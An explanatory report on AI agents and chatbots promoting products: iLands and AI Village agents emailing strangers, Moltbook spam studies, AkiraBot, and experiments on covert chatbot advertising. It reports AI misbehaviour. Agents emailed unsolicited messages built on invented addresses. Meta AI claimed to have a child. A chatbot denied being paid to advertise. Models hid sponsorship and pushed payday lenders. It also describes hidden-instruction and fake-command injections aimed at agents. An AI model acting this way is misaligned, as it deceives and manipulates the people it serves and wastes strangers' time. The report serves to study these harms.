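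The unsubscribe link appeared by September 14. Koebler confirmed that recipients could use it to refuse either one email or all email from iLands. Refusing all email solves much of the coordination problem for anyone who does it, since one refusal covers every agent on the platform, but the first message still gets through. If 27,000 agents each sent one email a month, about 900 would go out every day, many to people who had never heard of iLands and had no earlier chance to refuse. Deduplication and rate limits would apply before that first message, but Tang gave no date for them.

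Recipients also had a cruder remedy, an ordinary mail filter. The emails to Smith all came from the domain iLands.app, and both Razzlo's and Christopher's ended with a line identifying the sender as an AI agent on iLands. A filter can catch either the domain or the line, so these emails are much easier to block than those Robin Sloan described, which agents sent from their principals' own accounts.

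The Mastodon administrator jaz (2026), who helps run the Welsh server toot.wales, announced a fee for AI agents of $100 per account and $10 per email. The email fee alone would keep an average iLands agent running for 43 days. An agent named Arkady, whose operator jaz doesn't identify, had signed up before reading the policy. It wrote to ask for its account to be deleted because it couldn't meet the terms. jaz planned to remind it that it still owed $110, but nothing suggests that jaz ever collected the money.

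iLands kept growing. On October 23 its homepage showed 77,508 active agents, of which 5,210 had posted, interacted or updated a profile on X. The same page presented Pip's email to Shevlin as a success, a little over a month after Tang had apologised to Sebo for emails with much the same purpose. The agent behind the favour_ilands post had meanwhile drawn its own line between the two practices. It wrote that the agents in Smith's story had emailed strangers who never asked, whereas it wrote "where people came looking". Its post ended with an offer to check readers' claims and an iLands email address.

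### Thank-you emails from AI Village

Agents with no bills to pay have also written to strangers. The thank-you note to The Carpentries came from AI Village, a project in which a non-profit called Sage gives a group of agents computers, a shared chat and a goal, and publishes what they do. For Christmas 2025 the goal was to "do random acts of kindness". On Christmas Day an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 thanked Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go, for his decades of work. Pike replied with an obscene public post and wrote that he couldn't remember being so angry.

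Willison reconstructed the agent's steps from its published records. The agent found Pike's address by adding ".patch" to the web address of a change he had made on GitHub, which reveals the author's email. It then wrote six paragraphs in Gmail, pressed Send and checked that the number of messages in the Sent folder had gone from 58 to 59. Because it was counting messages sent, it could record its third act of kindness as complete without learning whether Pike had welcomed it. The first two had been emails to the programmers Anders Hejlsberg and Guido van Rossum, roughly fifteen minutes apart.

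Four Claude agents in the project had already sent about 300 emails to charities and game journalists over two weeks that autumn, around five a day each. Most of the emails contained factual errors, and many can't have reached anyone because the agents had invented most of the addresses. Willison thought Sage's worry about the errors missed the point. He thought a person should decide whether to take up a stranger's time, and that Sage had let agents decide without review.

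Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of AI Village, answered that the agents need access to the real world for the project to learn what they can do there. He added that the emails had probably wasted very little time, which is probably right. But he conceded that Sage should have acted when the agents first emailed organisations. Sage had now told them not to send unsolicited email, and he said they were complying so far. Willison at first thought disabling their accounts would be better, then realised that an agent with free use of a computer could open a new one elsewhere.

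Sage could make this change in a day because it ran a handful of agents and set their goal itself. On iLands, users create the agents, and one instruction from the company would have to work on tens of thousands of them. A limit on outgoing mail would be more dependable, since it wouldn't rely on each agent to comply.

### An agent with 24 hours to more than double its money

On September 2, 2026, the security expert Bruce Schneier published two emails in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*. The first came from an agent called Tenner, which described itself as a Claude model with a rented server, a limited computing budget and a cryptocurrency wallet containing $4.75. It had 24 hours to bring the wallet to $10. Three rules barred it from borrowing its operator's identity, from forging documents or defeating identity checks, and from claiming to be human to anyone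 who sincerely asked.

Tenner had to earn $5.25 in a day, about 23 times what an average iLands agent spends, but its email offered nothing for sale. In the email, Tenner reported that no identity check had stopped it in twenty hours, because other barriers always came first. Many sites showed it captchas, puzzles meant to keep programs out. GitHub refused its connection. Payment services such as Stripe and PayPal would have taken two days to pay out, so money from a customer who used one would have arrived too late. On a marketplace built for AI agents, the only job that paid quickly enough required a stake of $13.27 to win $10.50.

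The email ended with "No ask". Tenner asked for no money, but it included links to its findings. The second email linked to a different website and suggested that Schneier might find its sender's research "worth a link". This email described a survey of sign-up forms on Lemmy, a network of discussion forums, in which 8 of 257 forms contained instructions meant to catch bots. A link from Schneier's widely read blog is valuable, and he printed both emails in full.

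It is unclear how much of this an agent did alone. When a reader suggested that a person might be posing as an autonomous AI, Schneier replied "Possibly" and added that both emails read like AI writing.

A reader commenting on Schneier's post described a closer parallel to iLands, an experiment by the mathematician Hannah Fry in which an agent called Cass ran a business selling novelty mugs. Faced with termination if it didn't make a sale, Cass reportedly emailed about 200 strangers, including a journalist. The account is secondhand, but the incentive it describes resembles the one on iLands, though the deadline was much shorter and one agent sent all the emails.

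Tenner's most useful complaint was that websites turned it away just as they would a bot that hid being an AI, even though it disclosed that it was one in the first line of everything it posted. It concluded that such defences reward concealment. Email filters create a similar incentive if they block the iLands agents by the line that identifies them as AI, because an operator can leave that line out to get more messages through.

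## Automated promotion in public forums, from Moltbook to Reddit

Moltbook is a discussion site for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. It copies the layout of Reddit, where people post, comment and vote in thousands of communities organized by topic. Agents post on Moltbook, although their owners can tell them what to write. Researchers could download most of the posts, and several teams have counted what was in them.

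Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model work on its owner's computer. An owner who wanted an agent to join gave it a set of instructions from Moltbook. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) explains that these instructions told the agent to fetch a file from the site at regular intervals and follow it. The interval was a few hours at first and 30 minutes from February 5. In practice, the agent read the feed and might comment or post. Both the owner and the site had therefore asked the agent to take part, but the other agents hadn't asked to hear about any products it promoted, and their owners paid for the computing used to read about them.

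### Why the estimates run from 3% to 63%

Estimates of how much of Moltbook was spam or commercial activity range from 3% to 63%, mostly because the researchers counted different things.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Humans welcome to observe*, came closest to counting solicitations on Moltbook. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to sort posts from the site's first five days by main purpose. On 381 posts that two people had already sorted, the model's labels matched theirs about 92% of the time. Promotion, which included launches, announcements and recruitment, made up 10.0% of posts. Another 9.0% fell under "economics", which covered tokens (units of a cryptocurrency), tips and trading signals. That category included the launch of a token called $CLAWS, which its author was clearly promoting. Commercial solicitations therefore probably made up no more than 19% of posts, and possibly less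 than 10%, since some of the promoted projects were free.

Jiang and colleagues counted only 3.4% of the posts as spam, but they used the word for test messages and flooding. Their example is the post "This is a test post from Anna". Many of the promotional posts might also count as spam in the usual sense.

In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) found cryptocurrency keywords in 55.5% of posts. They warn that this figure is too high because the keywords included "MOLT", which is part of the site's name and appeared in 44,094 posts. If none of those posts contained another keyword, the share would fall to 23.5%. The best figure from this method lies between the two, but it would still include posts that only discuss prices.

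The 63% comes from *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (Ayan, 2026), and most of it consists of token operations rather than conversation. Outside developers had introduced a system called MBC-20, in which an agent claimed, or "minted", new tokens by posting a short line of code. A separate website processed these posts and credited the agent. On February 9, token operations accounted for 356,484 of the day's 371,221 posts. Agents that posted to mint tokens weren't asking anyone to buy anything, so their posts were more like public claim forms than advertisements. Only 8.2% of the token posts received a comment, but they still filled the feed that other agents had to read. After Ayan removed them, 815,779 posts in ordinary language remained, of which 10.6% were about cryptocurrency and finance.

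Scams were much rarer than either promotion or minting. In *When Agents Talk*, 10a Labs (2026) classified 18.3% of posts as toxic, manipulative or malicious. Most of these were manipulative, a category that includes appeals to fear and demands for obedience. Only 1.5% were malicious, and these included attempts to steal passwords or take over computers as well as scams. The largest group of malicious posts was a trading-signal scam, with about 200 posts from two accounts. Another group, of about 112 posts linking to cryptocurrency scams, came from 112 accounts, which makes the senders harder to block.

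These categories also overlap. Jiang and colleagues classed a post for an "AI religion" as manipulative. It promised that "holders shall be spared" when Skynet, the hostile AI of the *Terminator* films, takes over, which reads as both a threat and a pitch for a token.

Zerhoudi and colleagues estimated a much higher malicious share, 7.2%. They converted each post and comment into numbers that represent its meaning, then gave it the label of the most similar group of posts that Jiang's team had labelled. This method labelled 48% of economic posts and comments malicious, compared with 6% of economic posts in Jiang's own data. Zerhoudi's data covers later dates and includes comments, which may explain part of the difference. But the method relies on similarity, and honest posts about a token look a lot like dishonest ones, so the lower figures are more believable.

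| Study | Period in 2026 | Sample | How the researchers sorted it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Jan 27–31 | 44,376 posts | Language model, checked against 381 posts sorted by people | 10.0% promotion, 9.0% economics, 3.4% spam |
| Zhang and colleagues | Jan 28–Feb 5 | 137,485 posts | Keywords | 55.5% cryptocurrency, which is too high |
| 10a Labs | Jan 28–Feb 13 | 228,684 posts | Language model, with people reviewing about 400 posts | 18.3% toxic, manipulative or malicious, including 1.5% malicious |
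| Zerhoudi and colleagues | Jan 27–Mar 9 | 1,312,238 posts | Spam flag in the site's data | 10.0% spam |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | Jan 27–Mar 9 | 2,494,810 posts and comments | Similarity to posts already labelled | 16.9% promotion, 8.4% economics, 1.6% spam |
| Ayan | Jan 27–Mar 29 | 2,194,643 posts | Text patterns, then grouping by topic | 62.8% token operations; 10.6% of the rest about cryptocurrency and finance |

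Counting only posts misses much of the promotion. Zerhoudi and colleagues extracted 971,325 links and found 80% of them in comments. Nearly half of all the links led to clawhub.ai, a site where people share add-ons for OpenClaw. The researchers thought the overall pattern looked like automated comment spam, though some of these links presumably answered somebody's question.

### Many accounts and few operators

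On January 31, an account called Hackerclaw published 4,999 posts in one minute, although Moltbook's instructions allowed only one post every half-hour. 10a Labs attributes 7,179 posts that day to Hackerclaw and a similarly named account, thehackerman, and thinks one person probably controlled both. Most of the posts offered "Karma for Karma" (karma is the score an account earns from upvotes), and others contained fake system commands meant to make agents upvote or follow the sender. The posts sold nothing, but an account with many votes and followers is useful for promoting something later.

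The flood also affects how to interpret early research. Jiang and colleagues reported that busier hours were more harmful. Their most extreme example was the hour from 16:00 on January 31, when 4,995 posts, two-thirds of that hour's total, were toxic, manipulative or malicious. Hackerclaw's 4,999 posts went up at 16:06, so the spike seems to reflect one person running a script more than a broader rise in hostility. Excluding that hour lowers the harmful share of the whole sample from 18.6% to 8.8%.

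It is hard to say how common such coordination was. Zhang and colleagues looked for agents with matching names, duplicate text or suspiciously similar hours of activity, and found at least one of these signs in 13.7% of agents. In the largest operation they identified, 136 accounts posted the same minting command 2,411 times. This is weaker evidence of coordination than it sounds, because a minting command is a fixed line of code, and two strangers who wanted the same token would post identical text.

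Zerhoudi and colleagues concluded the opposite, that Moltbook had no bot farms. Owners had to verify their agents through an account on X, and all but eight of the 106,916 linked X accounts had only one agent. But one person can open many X accounts, and 71% of the linked accounts had neither a profile picture nor a description. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) cites contrary evidence from a leak, in which the security company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts ran the site's claimed 1.5 million agents. Li also found that four accounts wrote 32% of all comments over two weeks. Their share dropped to 0.5% after the site intervened.

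### How far people directed the posts

Li used posting times to try to separate agents acting on their own from agents following an owner's prompts. An agent that follows its schedule should post at fairly even intervals, whereas people give instructions at irregular times. For each agent with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the intervals between posts by their average. Li classified agents with a result below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. By this test, 15.3% of the 9,838 agents were autonomous and 54.8% were human-influenced, with the rest in between.

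After a security breach, Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours, and owners then had to log their agents in again. The agents with irregular timing came back first, as one would expect if their owners were paying closer attention.

The 54.8% figure is probably too high, because irregular timing can have causes other than human influence. Zerhoudi and colleagues applied the same measure to the posts and comments of the 100 most active agents still running in March, and 99 of them were irregular. Many acted more than once a minute, in bursts that no person could have typed. A change of schedule can also make an agent's timing irregular. An agent that posted every four hours for five days and then every half-hour for another five would score about 1.2, and Li would class it as human-influenced even if no person had intervened.

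The timing of an agent's posts may show when a person last intervened, but it can't show who wanted a product promoted. 10a Labs points out that owners write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. An owner can put a sales pitch into those files once and leave the agent to post it on a regular schedule. Consistent with this, Li found that promotional wording was about as common among agents that posted on a regular schedule as among those that posted irregularly.

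### Complaints, votes and rules

Some agents objected to the minting. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, examined 160 communities unrelated to cryptocurrency and found minting commands in 47 of them. Of the 886 posts they found discussing the commands, 305 were complaints. One agent wrote that "every other post is mbc-20 mint spam". Feng and colleagues take this as evidence that agents enforce a community's norms.

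Zerhoudi and colleagues found no such enforcement, largely because agents rarely downvoted. Posts received 19,340 downvotes, compared with nearly 3.2 million upvotes. This is compatible with the finding that agents complained, because a complaint doesn't hide a post, and there was only about one complaint for every 2,000 minting posts across the site. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (Manik and Wang, 2026) likewise found that agents endorsed posts more often than they corrected them. Corrections were more common when a post urged readers to do something, which is encouraging because most sales pitches also urge readers to act.

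Votes are poor evidence of what agents liked. Four of the ten most upvoted posts in Jiang's data had a token's name in the title, and three of those had more than 100,000 upvotes each. However, Zhang and colleagues describe a post that included working code for casting many votes at once. In their data, cryptocurrency posts scored about a third as much as other posts on average but drew more comments, which may have come from bots.

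On February 14, Moltbook told agents not to promote cryptocurrency in its main community, which held most of the site's posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that cryptocurrency posts there fell by 83%, from 24,055 a day in the week before the ban to 4,167 a day in the week after. But the week before included the minting peak of February 9, and all other posts in the community fell by about 79% over the same period. Cryptocurrency's share of posts fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%, so the ban can't have caused most of the immediate drop. The share fell to 15.1% later in the month, so the ban may have worked slowly.

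Any earlier improvement didn't last. On February 25, Moltbook began making agents solve a maths puzzle before their posts became visible, and also relaxed its advice about following other accounts. In the following week, posts about cryptocurrency rose to 53.1% of all posts in the main community, and the share of posts flagged as spam across the site rose from 8.3% to 15.6%. Because the two changes came together, their effects can't be separated, but a maths puzzle seems poorly suited to keeping out programs built on language models.

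A plainer instruction seems to have had a larger effect. Around March 1, Moltbook rewrote the file that agents fetched to tell them not to post "just because it's been a while". Daily posts fell 48% from the days before. Few human forums could do the same, because their moderators can't rewrite what members read before deciding whether to post.

Hidden promotion is harder to stop than minting. Al-Lawati, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose in *Moderation by Interrogation* that moderators question the agent behind a post instead of judging only its text.

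By the end of March, Moltbook was much quieter. Half the comments in Ayan's two months of data had appeared by the ninth day. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 93% of the agents that had acted at least five times on the site had stopped by early March. The minting had largely subsided too, and the remaining agents wrote thousands of posts a day, mostly in ordinary language.

### Whether agents respond to a pitch

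Counting promotional posts doesn't show whether they work. The Decoder's *Moltbook, the 'thriving' social network for AI agents* describes a test by two researchers at the security company Zenity Labs. They posted links to a website they controlled, and more than 1,000 different agents visited it within a week. In the lab, the models they tested ignored crude hidden commands and ranked spam-like posts lower. Posts that told a story, such as one that began "I audited the Agent Mesh. Here is what I found," did much better.

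The researchers boosted their posts with several accounts and coordinated upvotes, so an ordinary promoter might get fewer visits, and those visits may not lead to purchases. Even so, the result suggests that agents filter promotion by style, which a promoter can easily change.

Microsoft Research tested purchases in Magentic Marketplace, a simulation it released in November 2025. Agents acting for customers looked for restaurants and home repairs, and agents acting for businesses sent them offers. The customers' agents strongly tended to accept the first offer they received. The researchers estimated that answering quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of offering better quality.

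They also let businesses cheat with false credentials, invented popularity and hidden instructions. When the cheating business used hidden instructions, some models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, sent their payments to it, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 resisted. Those models are now old, and newer ones may choose more carefully.

A preference for the first offer would be bad for shared conversations because it would reward businesses for having agents watch every thread and answer each request within seconds, before working out whether their product suits the person asking. On Moltbook, the median first comment already arrived after 16 seconds in Zhang's data and 55 seconds in Zerhoudi's.

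### Automated messages in human forums

AI chatbots have posted uninvited replies in people's online groups since at least April 2024. That month, a parent in a private Facebook group in New York asked about schooling for a child who was both gifted and disabled. Meta AI, the chatbot made by Facebook's parent company, replied that it had a child like that too and described the child's experience in a city programme for gifted pupils. When members challenged it, it said that it was a language model and had no children. The Associated Press also reported that the chatbot had offered nonexistent items to members of a group for giving away unwanted goods.

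According to Facebook's help page, Meta AI would join a group discussion if someone asked a question and nobody answered within an hour. The group's administrators could switch this off, but members who preferred to wait for a person could not. Meta said the technology was new and would not always give the answers the company intended.

The chatbot replied under its own name and had nothing to sell, but the case is relevant because it invented a child. Parents ask other parents about schools because they want to hear from somebody with experience, and a language model can write a convincing account of experience on any subject. A seller could use an unlabeled model to post testimonials from customers who don't exist.

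AkiraBot, which the security company SentinelOne described in April 2025, promoted services that promised to raise a website's position in search results. It sent its pitches through contact forms and chat windows on small businesses' websites. An OpenAI model tailored each message to the business receiving it, which made the pitches hard to filter. The software could also get past captchas, and it reached more than 80,000 sites in four months.

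If someone at each of the 80,000 sites spent ten seconds on the message, the recipients lost about 220 hours, worth roughly $6,700 at $30 an hour. At one cent per message, the sender would have spent $800. OpenAI disabled the account key that the software used. That was quicker than asking every business to improve its filters, but it only works when the sender relies on a company that can cut off access, so it would not stop someone who runs an open model on their own computer.

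Promoters have to join a forum before they can post there, whereas a contact form takes them straight to a site's owner. Kyle Kingsbury, a programmer who helps run a small Mastodon server for a queer leather community, wrote in July 2025 that joining had become easier for spammers. Applicants to his server have to write a sentence or two about themselves and their connection to the community. For years this kept nearly all spammers out, because an account on a server with several hundred members wasn't worth a minute of their time.

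The moderators received a friendly, relevant application that sounded a little like a chatbot. They gave the applicant the benefit of the doubt, and the new account began promoting a market research company. Unlike the iLands agents that asked Mastodon administrators for accounts, this applicant didn't say it was an AI. With a language model, faking an application took less than a minute.

In June 2026, reports described marketing posts on r/biohackers, a Reddit community about supplements and self-experimentation, that were meant to influence chatbots' answers. The intended customers may not be members of the forum, because a chatbot that searches the web can read a recommendation on Reddit and repeat it to somebody who has never visited the site.

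Promoters benefit because a post that costs the same as before can now contribute to many chatbot answers, each with its own chance of a sale. The post only has to stay up long enough for a chatbot to find it, so it doesn't have to persuade the forum's regulars, who know the subject and might object. The chatbot may also leave out the sceptical replies, along with the username and posting history that would have made a careful reader suspicious.

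Companies posed as happy customers on forums long before chatbots existed, but AI agents make it easier to write many different posts and keep each account's story consistent. The Zenity test on Moltbook suggests that such posts would resemble first-hand reports, as the ones that attracted agents did. First-hand reports are also what members of a forum about supplements most want to read.

### What a group pays

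Moderators are the first to lose time. If a moderator needs two minutes to decide whether a post is a disguised advertisement, the check takes $1 worth of time at $30 an hour, or 100 times what the agent spent on writing the post. The check is still worthwhile for the group, because deleting the post before 1,000 people each spend ten seconds on it saves them almost three hours in total. But moderators are usually volunteers, and the time they save is other people's. Many forums ban undisclosed bots, but a ban saves no work if someone still has to identify them.

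Screening newcomers has less visible drawbacks. Suppose 100 real people and 10 fake ones apply to a server, and its moderators catch 90% of the fakes but wrongly reject 5% of the real applicants. They admit 95 real people and one fake. If 1,000 fakes apply and the moderators are just as good at spotting them, 100 get in, outnumbering the real newcomers. At two minutes per application, the reading time rises from less than four hours to about 37.

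To get back to admitting only one fake, the moderators would have to catch 99.9% of them. When fake applications are well written, the only way to come close is to reject everybody who sounds slightly generic. If that excluded 30% of real applicants, 30 people would lose their place to keep out 99 more fakes. Applicants who are shy about personal details, or who used a chatbot to improve their English, would be most at risk. They would probably never find out why they were refused, and the moderators would not learn of their mistakes.

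A server can instead ask existing members to vouch for new ones. Vouching is hard to fake in bulk, but it excludes anyone who doesn't already know a member. That is a serious loss for a community like Kingsbury's, where some people may join because they know nobody like themselves. Waiting periods are gentler, but a promoter can let accounts age or buy old ones.

Lastly, automated promotion harms members who have nothing to do with it. Suppose ten people in a thread recommend the same supplement and two of them are fake. Readers who can't tell which two will trust all ten less, so the eight honest members lose influence. Robin Sloan made the same complaint about flattering emails, but in a forum the suspicion is public. Someone who has tried a product and liked it can expect others to ask whether they work for the company, and may decide not to post.

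## Experiments on chatbots that advertise while they help

Experiments in one-to-one chats test more directly whether promotion changes what people choose. In most of them, people had gone to the chatbot for help, so they were already inclined to trust the source of the promotion.

### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

A shop assistant who explains that the more expensive coat is warmer is persuading the customer, who can feel the coat and knows that the assistant wants a sale. Manipulation changes a choice by hiding or distorting something the person needs to judge the advice, such as who paid for it or the price or quality of the alternatives. One test is whether the influence would still be effective if the person could see how it worked. Neither the number of people swayed nor the harm done determines whether influence is manipulative, because an honest argument can convince nearly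 everyone and an openly sponsored recommendation can be terrible advice.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots*, use linguistics to draw a similar line. They start from the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for cooperative conversation, under which speakers should be truthful, relevant and clear, and give as much information as the listener needs. People expect an assistant to follow these rules, so one that recommends a product without giving the price can mislead them even if everything it says is true.

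Some commercial influence is welcome. In *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, Qiu and Mei (2026) point out that people have limited attention and may benefit from hearing about a relevant product. Qiu and Mei want people to be able to discount or opt out of an influence, which people can't do unless they notice it.

The same sentence can be persuasion or manipulation, depending on the circumstances. *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024) includes an invented chat in which a customer asks for a leather bag and the assistant suggests fabric ones, "slightly more expensive but stylish and sustainable". This is persuasion because the customer is told about the higher price and can refuse. It would be manipulation if the shop had a suitable leather bag and the assistant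 didn't mention it because fabric bags earned more.

### Product placement in everyday answers

Tang, Sun and colleagues, in *Ads That Talk Back* (2025), built a chatbot that advertised inside its answers. When a user asked for a nine-day itinerary for Seoul, for example, the software assigned the request to the topic "Travel" and picked the booking company Expedia from a list. It also inferred from the conversation that the user was a man in his mid-thirties who liked travel. It then gave the language model the request, the product and the profile, and told it to work the product into a useful answer. Someone who wanted a personal website could get code with a placeholder link to LinkedIn, and someone who wanted a diet and exercise routine could get a recommendation for the app MyFitnessPal.

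The researchers recruited 179 people in the United States and told them the study was about the chatbot's personality. Each person used the chatbot for creative writing, a planning task such as a meal plan, and work writing such as a cover letter. They then chose a task of their own and had three minutes of free use. A third had a chatbot without advertisements, a third had one with hidden advertisements, and the rest had one that put a "Sponsored" link in the corner of any answer containing an advertisement. About half the people with each version used OpenAI's GPT-4o and the others used the older GPT-3.5, which made six groups of 28 to 31 people.

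Most people who received advertisements noticed the products, but fewer realised they were being advertised. One participant thought the chatbot had mentioned LinkedIn Learning because it was a brand people could trust. Only 51.7% of those shown the label noticed it, and only two people clicked on it. Many more complained to the chatbot, with requests such as "Remove the portion about Nike, please." When one participant asked the chatbot whether it was being paid to advertise, it answered no. This denial is the clearest manipulation in the study, because the participant had asked directly about what the chatbot was hiding.

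The advertisements made the answers slightly worse. Tang and Shin (2026), in *You probably wouldn’t notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, report a loss of 3% to 4% on many tasks, but the average score across six standard tests of reading, mathematics, coding and knowledge fell by less than one percentage point. General knowledge and coding scores each fell by more than two points, while two other scores rose slightly.

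Such tests also miss the oddest harm, which is advertising that readers take for the user's own words. In a cover letter for a teacher, the chatbot wrote that the applicant used the design program Canva to make classroom materials, apparently just to mention Canva. An employer would have read this as the applicant's own claim, much as reviewers could mistake Copilot's Raycast tip for Zach Manson's.

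Participants rated the chatbot before the survey mentioned advertising. Those who had used GPT-4o with advertisements found it more helpful than those who had used it without. When the advertisements were hidden, they also viewed the products 19.1% more positively than people in any other group. Participants rated GPT-4o lower when its advertisements were labeled. After later questions mentioned advertising, participants mostly described the advertisements negatively, and some felt tricked. Their good opinion seems to have depended partly on not knowing about the advertising, which suggests manipulation. However, the size of the effect is uncertain, because in a group of 31, six people answering differently would move a percentage by 19 points.

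The study is weaker evidence that the advertisements changed what people did, because the researchers didn't count purchases. Tang and colleagues illustrate manipulation by GPT-4o with a participant who planned to try the meal plan it had suggested. But following a meal plan isn't buying a product, and people who had seen no advertisements also said they would act on the chatbot's advice.

### Steering readers to a random book

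Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured choices directly by asking 2,012 American e-book readers to pick a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. The software randomly selected one in five of the displayed books to treat as sponsored. The sponsored books were therefore no better or worse on average than the others, and readers unaffected by promotion would have picked one about 20% of the time.

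Some participants used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books near the top. The others chatted with one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The table's last column gives participants' average accuracy when they tried to name the promoted books. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming promoted books |
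|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search page with a chat made little difference to the share of people who chose a sponsored book, and the gap between the first two rows could be due to chance. Telling the model to persuade nearly tripled that share. If purchases rose by the same proportion, an advertiser that makes the same profit on each sale could pay about 2.7 times as much per conversation and still break even. The five models had similar effects.

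The models praised almost every sponsored book and often tailored the praise to the reader. They attached caveats to the other books or described them too flatly to interest the reader. They rarely made outright false claims. Readers were especially likely to choose a sponsored book when the model disparaged the others. The researchers did not vary these tactics experimentally, so they couldn't be sure which ones caused the choices.

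The sponsored books had been picked at random, so the extra caveats about the other books were not based on their quality. A reader would take these caveats as information about the books, when they actually depended on who the sponsor was. This is manipulation even though the model hardly ever lied.

Labels may not do much because they identify the sponsored book but don't show that the model is underselling the others. The researchers tested a version with a warning and labels about two weeks after the unlabelled one, with different participants. Sponsored choices were 5.7 percentage points lower, a difference that was not statistically significant. A useful effect is still possible, since the published margins of error run from a drop of about 12 points to a rise of about one. But even a drop of 12 points would have left nearly half of readers choosing a sponsored book, more than twice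 the share on the search page.

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. The researchers then told participants about the promotion and let them choose again. The share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in each group that had used a persuasive chatbot, compared with about one point in the search group. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had created genuine conviction, because most people stood by their choices.

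That conclusion is too favorable to the chatbots. The books cost $7.40 on average, yet most people in every group preferred a dollar, so few of them can have cared much about the book they picked. Participants also couldn't exchange a sponsored book for an unsponsored one, so keeping it showed only that they preferred it to a dollar, not that they preferred it to the book the model had undersold. People choosing a loan or a laptop might resist more strongly, but they would also lose more if they didn't.

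A chatbot can also increase sales without a sponsor. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users* describes an experiment in which customers were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the original. The summaries put a more positive slant on the reviews. If the slant is unintended, it is a mistake rather than manipulation, but a shop that knew about it and used the summaries to sell more would be manipulating its customers.

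### Models with a commission to earn

Wu and colleagues tested 23 models by asking each to act as a flight-booking assistant for a company that earned extra commission from certain airlines. The instructions encouraged the models to favour these airlines but didn't require it. The sponsored flight cost nearly twice as much as the alternative.

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. The table gives the results for five of them on this and two other tests. In one, the customer asked to book a particular airline, and the model could bring up an unrequested sponsored flight. The middle column shows how often models that brought it up failed to mention the sponsorship. In the other, a customer in financial trouble asked for advice, and the model's instructions mentioned payday lenders, whose short-term loans are very expensive.

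| Model | Recommended the dearer sponsored flight | Hid the sponsorship of a flight it brought up | Recommended a payday lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | about 37% | over 60% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 69% | over 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% | over 60% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 98% | 0–1% |

No model did well on everything. Claude 4.5 Opus was the least likely of the five to recommend the more expensive flight and almost never recommended a payday lender, but it was also the worst at disclosing sponsorship. Grok 4.1 Fast promoted sponsored flights the most and was the most open about their sponsorship. These models are now about a year old, and newer ones may behave differently.

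All the models brought up a sponsored flight in at least some cases where the customer had asked for another airline, GPT-5.1 in 88% of them and Grok 4.1 Fast in all of them. The published figures for Claude 4.5 Opus conflict, with 28% to 50% in the text and 56% to 90% in the results table. An unrequested suggestion is a small nuisance if the model states the price and the sponsorship, and the customer can decline it in a few seconds. But on average the models left out the sponsorship 65% of the time and the price 21% of the time, and withholding either one is manipulative. The researchers found no false statements about the flights themselves.

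The models tried to solve every maths problem that a student brought them, so none withheld help to steer the student to a sponsored study service. Claude 4.5 Opus still promoted such a service in 25% of its answers and Grok 4.1 Fast in 47%, while GPT-5.1 never did. A promotion below the answer resembles GitHub's tips, since the reader still gets the help but has one more thing to skip.

In *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, the travel blog View from the Wing objected to the study. It argued that the experiment showed only that models follow instructions, which it considered good for safety, and that users had never asked about sponsorship. It also criticised the assumption that the cheapest flight is best. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of customers who seemed well-off and 49% of those who seemed poor. The blog thought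 this difference might be sensible because richer people pay more for an airline they prefer.

The blog is right that the study doesn't show any public chatbot steering its users, and a company that wants honest recommendations can leave the commission out of the instructions. But obedience doesn't explain all the results. The researchers told models to promote the payday lenders only when "doing so is necessary for the user's benefit", and every model in that test except Claude 4.5 Opus still recommended them at least 60% of the time. In another test, they told the models to act only in the customer's interest, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini still often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time.

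The point about richer customers is weaker because Wu and colleagues designed the two flights as equal products, so the more expensive one offered nothing extra. The models also recommended the more expensive flight in 31.5% of cases, on average, when the customer couldn't afford either. Customers have little reason to ask about sponsorship if they don't know that a payment exists.

Wadi and Ma (2026) study the same conflict of loyalties in *Whom Do AI Agents Serve?* According to *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), they vary the party a shopping agent works for and investigate an effect they call "role-induced sponsorship bias". The agent's role also matters in a shared conversation, because the agent could be working for a member, the platform or a seller, and readers often can't tell which.

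Customers have a simple defence. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeats the experiments of Wu and colleagues on twelve models. Asking for a comparison table, which took about thirty tokens (a sentence or two), removed the preference for sponsored products in every model. The table presumably works because it puts prices side by side, so a missing price is obvious. The request did not solve the problem of harmful products. A table of payday lenders, for example, might help someone find the cheapest one without showing that they would be better off not borrowing.

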